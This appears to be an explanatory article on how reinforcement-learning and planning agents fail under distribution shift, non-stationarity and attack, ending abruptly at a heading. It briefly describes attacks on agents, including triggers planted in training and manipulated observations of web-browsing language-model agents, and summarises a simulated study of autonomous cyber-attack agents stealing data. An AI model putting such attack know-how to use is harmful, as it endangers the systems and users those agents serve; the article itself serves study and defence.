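# Reinforcement-learning and planning systems in hostile and changing environments

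## What does a learned policy learn, and what does it take for granted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by acting, receiving a numerical score for the results, and adjusting. Unlike in supervised learning, the program isn't given the correct answer for each training example. Researchers and engineers have used the method to beat the best human players at Go, control industrial heating and cooling, and control plasma in fusion experiments. A program trained this way tends to do well in the conditions it was trained in, but later conditions may differ or keep changing, and sometimes an adversary chooses them. How well the program copes then depends a good deal on what its designers assumed when they defined the training problem.

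### The decision problem

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which is all the facts that affect what happens next. The agent receives an *observation* of that state and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. For a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet, the state is the position and speed of every joint, an action is a set of forces at the joints, and the reward is higher while the body stands than after it has fallen.

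Researchers model such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a plain MDP, the agent also observes the whole state. If it can't, the model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different move. A common remedy is a policy with memory, which acts on a history of observations instead of only the latest one.

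A language model trained by reinforcement learning to carry out a task over many steps is a policy in this sense. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, a test environment built as an online shop. The observation is the current web page and the task instruction. The action is text, such as a search query or a click on "buy now", and the environment returns the next page and a reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the whole field of such agents, including their use of tools and memory, in terms of MDPs and POMDPs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the language model as the policy.

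The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the possible starting states, the possible outcomes of each action, and any randomness in the policy. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner. The discount factor also determines how far ahead rewards matter to the agent. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and harm that arrives a minute later has practically no weight in the sum.

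### How trial and error shapes the network

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out more or less random. One large family of methods, called policy gradient, tunes them in a loop:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator for many episodes, with some randomness in its choices so that it tries different actions, and record what happens.
2. For each action taken, estimate the discounted reward that followed.
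3. Shift the parameters slightly, so that actions with better results than usual become more probable in similar states and actions with worse results less so.
4. Throw away the old records, run the changed policy, and repeat.

The mathematics behind step 3 is the policy gradient theorem, which the dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) states as follows, with $\theta$ for the parameters:

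$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \propto \sum_{s} p_\pi(s) \sum_{a} Q_\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and $p_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. The factor $p_\pi(s)$ weights each state's contribution to the adjustment, so states that come up often dominate it and a state that never comes up contributes nothing. The network will still produce some action in that state by generalizing from similar states, but training has never used a reward to correct that action.

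Other methods learn $Q$ directly and pick the action with the highest value. They too learn only from transitions the agent has recorded, and both families need a great many of them. A humanoid agent that DeepMind researchers trained in 2018 took nearly 300,000 episodes to learn to stand reliably. That many falls are rarely practical with a real machine, so most of the learning takes place in simulators.

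### Reacting, planning and self-play

A *reactive* policy passes the observation through its network once and acts on the output. A *planner* simulates the possible results of its available actions before choosing one. To do this, it needs a model of the environment, which may be a set of known rules, as in chess, or a second network trained to predict what happens next.

Searching every possible future soon becomes impractical, since the work grows as $(|S| \times |A|)^d$ for a search $d$ steps deep. A problem with three states and two actions has about 60 million branches at a depth of ten. Monte Carlo tree search therefore samples possible futures. From the current position, it follows moves that either look good so far or have had few trials. When it reaches a position it has not seen, it adds that position to the tree, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update the average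 for each move that led there. After a fixed number of these rounds, it plays the move with the best results.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combines this search with a neural network that has two outputs. One is a probability for each move, which keeps the search from spending time on hopeless branches. The other is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, which lets the search stop before the game ends. In training, the network learns to predict the results of the search, and the improved network then makes the search better. A planner of this type still depends on learned estimates to decide which moves to explore and how good a position is.

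The policy trains through *self-play*, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as agents' interaction with copies or past versions of themselves. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that this creates an automatic curriculum, because the opponents improve as the policy does and nobody has to design harder exercises by hand. But an agent that faces only its current self can overfit to that one style of play, so developers often store earlier versions and draw opponents from them. Murphy writes that this helps, but it did not stop people from beating superhuman Go programs with adversarial policies, which are strategies trained to defeat one particular agent.

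Self-play has since spread to driving. Gigaflow, a simulator that represents traffic as vehicles and lanes instead of camera images, produced a policy that drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). That figure comes from a self-play evaluation, so it measures how the policy drives among vehicles it also controls. *TerraZero* adds that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all vehicles the same dynamics. The models in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a step towards eventual deployment in the city of Tartu, performed worse than Gigaflow and in some respects drove differently from people.

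### The assumption behind the objective

The average in $J(\pi)$ is over a single process, with a fixed distribution of starting states, fixed transition probabilities and a fixed reward function. An environment is *stationary* if its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* lists stationarity among the key assumptions of the MDP, and observes that most deep reinforcement learning methods assume the world stays the same between training and use. If it does, a high score in training is good evidence of a high score later, but the score only measures performance in the training process. Researchers call a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and in use a *distribution shift*.

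Developers usually stop all learning when they deploy a policy, so the policy cannot correct itself. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had played only a few matches against people when the player MaNa found a strategy it could not counter, and the program did not learn a counter during the game.

The assumption can fail because the simulator was wrong from the start. Its friction, sensor noise or traffic differs from that of the real environment, and training fits the policy to the simulated version. This mismatch is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Theorists can bound the performance lost to a mismatch of a given size, but applying the bound requires knowing that size.

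A learned policy can also fail because the environment changes after training. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) distinguishes abrupt changes from gradual drift, in which the transition probabilities shift with a hidden quantity. The dissertation on sudden change gives the example of a commuter with a settled route to work. If construction blocks the road, a commuter who has never tried another route must search almost at random. The commuter also loses time every day, without knowing it, if a slow junction on an untried route becomes quick. A frozen policy is vulnerable to both kinds of loss.

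Someone may also choose the change in order to do harm. This is the worst case because the objective, $J(\pi)$, counts a disaster in proportion to its probability. A fall that happens once in 100,000 episodes barely lowers the average, so training does little to remove it and random tests will probably miss it. But an attacker who can find and create the conditions that lead to the fall can make it happen on most attempts.

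Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), the DeepMind researchers who trained the humanoid, measured the difference in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They started the humanoid from randomly drawn standing postures, and in the median case among five trained agents, it took about 110,000 episodes to see one fall. A tester who wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall would have needed more episodes than the whole of training had used. The researchers then built an adversary by training a second network to predict how likely a fall was from a given starting posture. This network learned from records of the agent earlier in its training, when it was weaker and fell more often. The adversary drew a batch of ordinary postures, tried only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

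The adversarial search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, and the typical saving across the agents was a factor of 3,100. The search took 6 minutes rather than 77 hours, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, the adversary found a crash after 5 episodes, while random testing took 1,000. All the starting conditions came from the training distribution, so the agents failed under conditions similar to those they had trained on. The method requires access to the agent's training records, which few outsiders would have, and it works only if weaker versions of the agent failed in ways related to the final version's failures. Real attackers may have less information, but they are not limited to ordinary starting conditions.

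### What an attacker can touch, and how much it knows

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sorts attacks by the part of the MDP they alter. Four vulnerabilities matter most for a *victim*, the agent under attack.

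| What the attacker controls | What changes for the victim | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The true state stays as it was, but the victim receives a false account of it | Stickers on a road sign that make a vision system misread it |
| Dynamics | The same action now leads to different results | Extra weight on a robot's arm |
| Its own moves, as an opponent | Every move is legal, but the victim meets situations that its training seldom produced | A driver who manoeuvres so as to provoke a mistake |
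| Training data or rewards | The victim learns a different policy from the one its developers intended | A hidden trigger, planted in training, that sets off a chosen action later |

Some of these powers are harder to get than others. Anyone allowed to enter a game or drive on a road can act as an opponent, and *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists an agent already inside the environment as one of two ways to deliver an attack. To control training data, an attacker needs access before the system goes into use. Planting a trigger is harder still, because the attacker must influence both the training data and the inputs the system receives afterwards, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes. The observations of a language-model agent that browses the web are unusually exposed, since strangers write much of what it reads.

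An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from its access to that system. A *white-box* attacker knows the system in full. For a reinforcement-learning agent, according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), this includes the policy, the value function (the agent's estimates of future reward) and possibly the model of the environment. A *black-box* attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs. A *gray-box* attacker has partial knowledge. For instance, it may observe states and rewards but not know the learning algorithm.

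Keeping a policy's internals secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a *surrogate*, a model that imitates the victim, develop an attack on it, and then use that attack on the real target. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* also includes black-box attacks that don't rely on a surrogate. One of them searches over the environment's dynamics and requires no knowledge of the victim's architecture. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind and values white-box attacks mainly for testing the worst case.

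The attacker may also know the defence. An *adaptive* attacker retrains or retunes its attack after seeing what the defender has done, so a defence that stops only earlier attacks offers little protection against it. According to NIST, researchers in the wider field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks have then broken them.

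## Why does performance fall when the environment differs from training?

A policy can fail badly even without an attacker. The simplest case is a one-time distribution shift, after which the environment stays fixed. How far performance falls depends on which part of the decision problem changed and what the policy relies on.

### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. They write the joint probability of the state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$ as a product:

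$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor can differ between training and use:

- **Starting states**, $p(s)$ at the beginning of an episode. A robot starts work in a room with a new layout.
- **Observations**, $p(o \mid s)$. Someone has moved the camera, so the same scene produces a different image.
- **Dynamics**, $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The robot carries a heavier load, and the same motor command moves it less.
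- **Rewards**, $p(r \mid s,a,s')$. The operator now wants something else. A frozen policy usually receives no reward in use, so it behaves as before and only its usefulness falls.

The remaining factor, $p(a \mid s,o)$, is the policy. It can also change, for instance if engineers round the network's numbers to fit it on a smaller chip.

These changes in turn affect which states an agent visits later in an episode. A slippery floor, for example, alters a walking robot's dynamics and pushes it into postures that its training barely covered.

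How far performance falls depends on the kind of change. Wibowo and colleagues compare published results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, trained with the common policy-gradient algorithm PPO. Its return was 5,751 without disturbance. Random noise added to its observations reduced the return by 84 per cent, to 901, while noise of the same standard deviation added to its actions reduced it by 34 per cent. Matching standard deviations may not make the two disturbances equally severe, but a test of one is clearly a poor guide to the effect of the other.

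Even two changes to the same factor, in this case the starting state, can have very different effects. In the driving simulator CARLA, a policy trained with an image-based method called SVEA scored about 90 in training, 98 under mildly different weather and 3.3 on new road layouts.

Some shifts are also hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left of a scene 70 per cent of the time. After the shift, it starts on the right 70 per cent of the time, but its camera now mirrors the image. It still observes "left" in 70 per cent of episodes, so it cannot detect the shift until it moves.

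### Why errors compound

An agent's mistake changes the situations it faces next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph is still as likely as before to label the next one correctly.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the network errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert met. If errors did not affect later steps, a task of $T$ steps would contain about $T\varepsilon$ of them. But one error can take the network into a situation the expert never met, and it may then keep making errors until the task ends. Since this can begin at any of $T$ steps and lead to up to $T$ errors, the expected number can reach the order of $T^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon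 = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is about 10 errors instead of 0.1.

Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous quantities such as forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of simple policies, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and small disturbances die out by themselves.

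Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, collects the expert's action for each state the policy reaches, adds these examples to the training data and retrains the policy. The number of errors then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, the guarantee is no better than before.

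Reinforcement learning trains an agent on states that its own actions produce, so a robot that often stumbles in the simulator learns to recover from those stumbles. A change in the environment can make the robot stumble in ways it never did in training, and its errors then start to compound.

### How much a small modelling error can cost

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the drop in performance. It compares the value of a fixed policy, meaning its expected discounted reward, in two environments with different transition probabilities. Let $P$ be the transition probabilities of the real environment under this policy, and $\hat P$ those of the simulator. Rewards are the same in both environments and lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the *total variation distance* between $P$ and $\hat P$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so turning one distribution into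 the other requires moving at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability.

1. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s'), \qquad \hat V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,\hat V(s')$$

2. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the immediate reward:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big]\hat V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

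3. The sum containing $P - \hat P$ is the effect of the error at this step. No value can exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ or fall below 0. Moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the worst state to the best therefore changes the average by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

4. The sum containing $V - \hat V$ is the effect of all later errors. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the two values in any state, this part is at most $\gamma\Delta$.

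5. Together these give $\Delta \le \gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible value is 100. An error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per step allows a difference of 9.9, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows 99, almost the maximum. The formula resembles $T^2\varepsilon$ because $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the task, here about 100 steps, and an error at any step can affect the reward from all later steps.

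These figures are upper bounds, not predictions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the classic formula overstates even the worst case, because it keeps adding an error of $\varepsilon$ at each step even after the errors add up to more than 1, the total probability. The paper's exact bound is about 9.0 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 49.7 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A simple pair of environments reaches this bound. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of moving from that state to one that gives no reward and has no exit.

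Most errors do less harm than that. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that the gap is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path the policy takes. Even large simulator errors don't add to the gap if they concern situations the policy never enters. The lemma applies to a fixed policy. If developers instead find the best policy for the simulator and use it in the real environment, it can fall short of the best policy for that environment by up to twice the limit.

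### An F-16 policy in other aircraft

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested a change of dynamics by moving a trained policy between simulated aircraft. The simulator models air combat beyond visual range, fought with radar and guided missiles. The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and decides when to fire. A conventional low-level controller turns those commands into movements of the control surfaces and throttle.

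A policy was trained only in the F-16, in one-on-one engagements with a scripted opponent. It was then frozen and tested in 960 engagements in each of five aircraft, once with controller settings made for that aircraft and once with the F-16's settings.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.81% | 53.13% |
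| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% |
| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% |
| Mean of the four unseen aircraft | 45.50% | 13.21% |

The policy had learned its tactics as commands, which worked only if the aircraft responded to them roughly as the F-16 had. A suitable controller made the aircraft respond that way. With the wrong controller, a command to turn or climb no longer produced the manoeuvre the tactics depended on.

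The mean of 45.5 per cent reflects differences in aircraft quality as well as how much skill carried over. A scripted policy also won more often in the F-22 (44 per cent) than in the F-16 (32 per cent), so the F-22's performance probably explains part of the 80 per cent.

Sun and Tan also trained a policy on all five aircraft. With controllers matched to each aircraft, it won 55.29 per cent of engagements overall, against 46.96 per cent for the F-16 policy. With the F-16's controller settings, it won only 0.34 per cent in the F-22 and 0.78 per cent in the F/A-18, so training on more aircraft did not make up for a controller that flew the aircraft badly. Only aggregate results of this archived experiment survive, with no repeated training runs to show how much they vary by chance. The results also come entirely from simulation, so they do not measure the gap to real aircraft, as flight tests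 do.

### The same network with new addresses

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested attack agents in a simulator called NetSecGame. The attacker starts on a random office computer in a small company network and has 100 steps to find the server that holds certain data, break into it and send the data to a machine on the internet. The study used six versions of the network that differed only in their numerical IP addresses, a change that a human attacker would hardly notice. Most of the agents trained on five versions, and all of them were tested on the sixth.

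Two of the agents use *meta-learning*, which means training across many tasks so that an agent can adapt to a new one with little practice. Only these two could update their parameters on the sixth network before the test.

| Agent | How it works | Wins on the unseen addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks any valid action | 6.0% |
| DQN, two versions | Frozen; estimates action values from 12 numerical features | 2.1% and 3.1% |
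| DDQN | Frozen; estimates action values from an encoded text description | 0% |
| Conceptual | Frozen; replaces addresses with descriptions of machines | 65.5% |
| Reptile | Meta-learning; practises on the new network | 2.8% |
| MAML | Meta-learning; practises on the new network | 40.0% |
| LLM-BERT | Frozen; a language model analyses the situation and smaller models choose the action | 51.6% |
| ReAct | Frozen; a language model reasons and then chooses the action | 95.1% |

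DDQN is the clearest case of memorization. Its text descriptions included the addresses, and when the researchers encoded states of the same network under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters. The part of the agent that chose actions therefore received unfamiliar inputs when a familiar network had new addresses. How far DDQN's performance fell is uncertain, because the paper reports a win rate of 100 per cent on the training networks in one place and zero on a familiar network in another.

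DQN's failure is harder to explain, since its 12 features, such as the number of services on a machine, contained no addresses. It won 25 to 35 per cent of episodes when trained and tested on the same network, so it had learned something specific to that setting, but the experiment does not show what. MAML used the same features and won 40 per cent after 150 practice episodes on the new network. However, it had also trained for 100,000 episodes, compared with DQN's 5,000, so the experiment cannot show that practice alone made the difference. Reptile trained as much as MAML and could also practise, but did worse than random choice.

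DQN, DDQN and Reptile failed in a similar way. They kept scanning the network and seldom went on to break into machines and take the data.

The conceptual agent avoided this because its designers had removed the addresses by hand. It stored a machine as, for example, "a host with port 22 open", so its learned values still applied after the renumbering. Training took 331,000 episodes, and when several machines fitted a description, the agent typically chose one at random. When it won, it took 50 steps on average, compared with 28 for ReAct.

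ReAct used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, with no training in the game. Its prompt contained the rules, the current state and its last ten actions, so it could choose its next action using whatever addresses it saw. It lost only 13 of 263 episodes, 12 of them because it reached the limit on invalid actions. LLM-BERT, whose smaller models had learned from records of ReAct's play, won 52.2 per cent of episodes on a familiar network and 51.6 per cent on the new one, so the new addresses hardly affected it. It often lost by repeating actions that achieved nothing.

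The comparison does not show that language models withstand distribution shift in general, because it covered only one unseen address range and did not change the network's structure. ReAct also drew on far more prior knowledge and computing power than the small neural networks.

### Training in many simulators at once

If a policy comes to depend on the details of one simulator, developers can train it in many. *Domain randomization* draws new simulator settings $\xi$, such as masses, friction and motor strength, for each training episode, and looks for the policy with the best average result:

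$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\, \xi)\big]$$

No single value of friction is then a safe thing to rely on, so training favours behaviour that works across the whole range.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They estimated each drone's physical parameters from flight data and trained policies in simulators that varied those parameters by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained one network over ranges wide enough to include both drones. They then tested each policy in three real 12-second flights around a figure-of-eight course and repeated each flight in simulation.

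| Variation in training | 3-inch drone: gates passed in simulation | 3-inch drone: gates passed in flight | 5-inch drone: gates passed in simulation | 5-inch drone: gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| One network for both drones | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

Policies trained without variation in the drone's parameters performed best in simulation but were almost useless in real flight. They had fitted one exact set of parameters, and the real drone's were slightly different. Varying the parameters by 10 per cent during training removed most of the problem. More variation made the drones slower. The 5-inch drone's average speed fell from about 8.7 metres per second at 10 per cent variation to 7.0 at 30 per cent. The shared network flew both drones, but policies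 made for one crashed in practically every simulated run on the other, even with 30 per cent variation, because the two drones' parameter ranges did not overlap.

The choice of range is therefore a compromise. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range that includes the true value may still help little if training almost never samples settings near that value, and that very broad ranges make policies cautious without fixing the failures seen in deployment. One response is to start with narrow ranges and widen each one automatically as the policy masters it.

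Randomizing simulator settings over a wider range cannot help with an effect that the simulator has no setting for. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* with TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. Policies trained with domain randomization completed 94.1 per cent of simulated walks within the training ranges, and a modestly lower 89.5 per cent when the researchers widened the ranges by a tenth and altered the ground friction. When the researchers made the simulated joints springy, an effect the training simulator had left out, two of the three policies fell and the other made no forward progress. On a real gym mat 6 centimetres thick, which gives way underfoot, every policy trained this way fell.

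Cha and colleagues instead create a small neural network with random parameters at the start of each training episode. The network pushes on the robot's joints depending on the robot's current state, so the method doesn't need a named setting for each effect. Policies trained against these disturbances completed 98.4 per cent of walks in the widened ranges, and all crossed the mat. With springy joints they stayed upright but walked at 0.36 metres per second instead of the commanded 0.8. The method covers more kinds of error than a list of physical parameters does, but the designers still decide how strong the disturbances can be and what they can act on. It also optimizes an average, so rare falls again have little effect on training.

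## What happens when the environment keeps changing?

Few systems face only a single shift. Prices, traffic and computer networks keep changing while an agent is in use, which makes its environment *non-stationary*. A frozen policy becomes outdated in such an environment because each change can widen the gap between the process it was trained on and the current one. As this gap (the error $\varepsilon$ in the simulation lemma) grows, so does the reward the policy can lose.

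Continuing to learn does not solve the problem by itself. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* that the agent has to balance remembering against forgetting. Old data may describe conditions that no longer exist, but an agent that discards too much has little left to learn from. A standard algorithm that makes no allowance for change can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

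### How much loss is unavoidable?

In a changing environment, the best policy today may not be the best tomorrow. *Dynamic regret* therefore compares the agent with the best policy for each moment. Over $M$ episodes it is

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(V_m^{*} - V_m^{\pi}\big)$$

where $V_m^{*}$ is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn in episode $m$, and $V_m^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of the policy the agent used.

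The *variation budget* $B$ is the total amount of change over $T$ steps. Each new episode adds the largest change in any action's expected reward since the previous episode, plus the largest change in any action's transition probabilities. A few large jumps can produce the same budget as many small ones.

Mao and colleagues studied *tabular* problems, which are small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, learns these values and resets its memory on a schedule. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, its regret is at most on the order of $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}H\,B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dividing by $T$ gives a bound on the average loss per step that is proportional to $(B/T)^{1/3}$.

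A rough calculation explains the cube root:

1. Suppose the agent restarts every $W$ steps. Learning from scratch costs about $\sqrt{W}$ in lost reward each time, so $T/W$ restarts cost about $T/\sqrt{W}$.
2. Between restarts, the agent's older data are out of date by as much as the environment has changed since the last restart. This costs up to about $W$ times the change in that block, or $WB$ over all the blocks.
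3. Longer blocks reduce the cost of relearning and increase the cost of stale data. The two are equal at $W = (T/B)^{2/3}$, and the total is then of the order of $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

No algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sketches why this is true for bandits, which are decision problems with no changing state. If the environment switches to a new problem every $W$ steps, and good and bad actions differ in reward by only about $1/\sqrt{W}$, the difference is too small to detect reliably in $W$ noisy trials. Any learner therefore loses about $\sqrt{W}$ in each block of $W$ steps. Each switch uses about $1/\sqrt{W}$ of the variation budget $B$, so blocks can be as short as $(T/B)^{2/3}$, and the total loss is again of order $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For tabular MDPs, Mao and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches their algorithm's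 regret except for a factor of $H^{1/3}$ and logarithms.

If the environment changes at a steady rate, $B/T$ is constant, so the guaranteed average loss doesn't shrink to zero however long the agent learns. The environment would have to change eight times more slowly to halve this loss, and a thousand times more slowly to cut it to a tenth. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, likewise note that under continuous change, average regret can vanish only if the environment settles down.

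Rare jumps are easier to handle than steady drift. With $L$ stationary periods between jumps, the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{LT}$, so a tenfold reduction in average loss requires jumps to be only a hundred times rarer. Predictable change can be easier still. If traffic depends on the hour, designers can add the time of day to the observation, which may make the problem stationary again.

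### Forgetting old data

The simplest way to adapt is to limit the influence of old data. A sliding window keeps only the most recent data, discounting gives older data less weight, and a scheduled restart deletes all data at set times. Each method has a setting that needs to match how fast the environment changes. A window that is too short gives noisy estimates, and one that is too long includes outdated data.

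RestartQ-UCB therefore needs $B$ in advance to set its restart schedule, but operators rarely know how much their environment will change. Mao and colleagues' second algorithm, Double-Restart Q-UCB, does not need $B$ because it tries several restart frequencies and favours those that yield more reward. These trials add a loss per step that shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$.

### Detecting a change and relearning

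Another approach is to keep learning from all the data until there is evidence of a change. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) proposed MASTER, an algorithm that runs copies of an ordinary learner for different lengths of time. It uses short runs to detect large changes and long runs to detect small ones, and it restarts when a test signals a change. They say it achieves the best possible rate without advance knowledge of the changes.

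MASTER has little practical use as a detector. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that its alarm cannot go off unless the planned run is at least 1.24 billion steps long. In the simplest case, a choice between two actions, the minimum is 143 billion steps. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. In *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), the same researchers later reported an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee.

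Their replacement, also called DARLING, monitors the environment directly:

1. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm.
2. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode with random actions and uses the results only to look for changes.
3. For each combination of state, action and step, it records the rewards and next states and tests whether their averages have shifted.
4. If any test raises an alarm, it deletes the learned values and the records and starts again.

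Probing is necessary because a good learner stops trying actions that looked poor, so it would not notice if one of them improved. The proof of DARLING's near-optimal rate assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect one by one, and that random actions reach every state often enough. In simulations of 50,000 episodes, with as many as 659 changes on average, DARLING earned more reward than the competing methods on all ten benchmarks, even though most of the tests broke those assumptions. It also did well under gradual drift. But the benchmarks were tabular or had a simple linear structure, and random probing would be unacceptable in a moving car or an aircraft.

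### Inferring a hidden context

A policy can also adapt without changing its parameters. Its designers train it under many conditions and give it a record of recent events, from which it infers the current condition, or *context*. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe the ideal version as a calculation of probabilities. If $\xi$ is a possible context, then

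$$p(\xi \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p(\xi)\prod_{i} p_\xi(o_{i+1}, r_i \mid o_i, a_i)$$

The better a context predicts the observations and rewards that followed the agent's actions, the more probability it gains. A trained network doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly, but it has to behave roughly as if it did.

Evidence that was correct when a system collected it can delay the system's response to a later change. For example, a walking robot might slip on half its steps on a wet floor and on one step in twenty on a dry one. If it starts out treating "wet" and "dry" as equally probable, three slips in a row make "wet" a thousand times more probable than "dry". But if it has taken 100 steps on a wet floor and then crosses to a dry one, it needs about 170 more steps, on average, before "dry" becomes more probable.

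Such a policy therefore has to give less weight to old evidence, but Run and Ding point out that this evidence can become useful again if earlier conditions return. The method works only if conditions last longer than the agent takes to recognize them. It also depends on training having covered similar conditions. Run and Ding criticize the usual tests, which measure average performance on unfamiliar tasks, because two agents can have the same average even if one recovers at once from each change and the other fails badly for a while.

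### Learning to adapt

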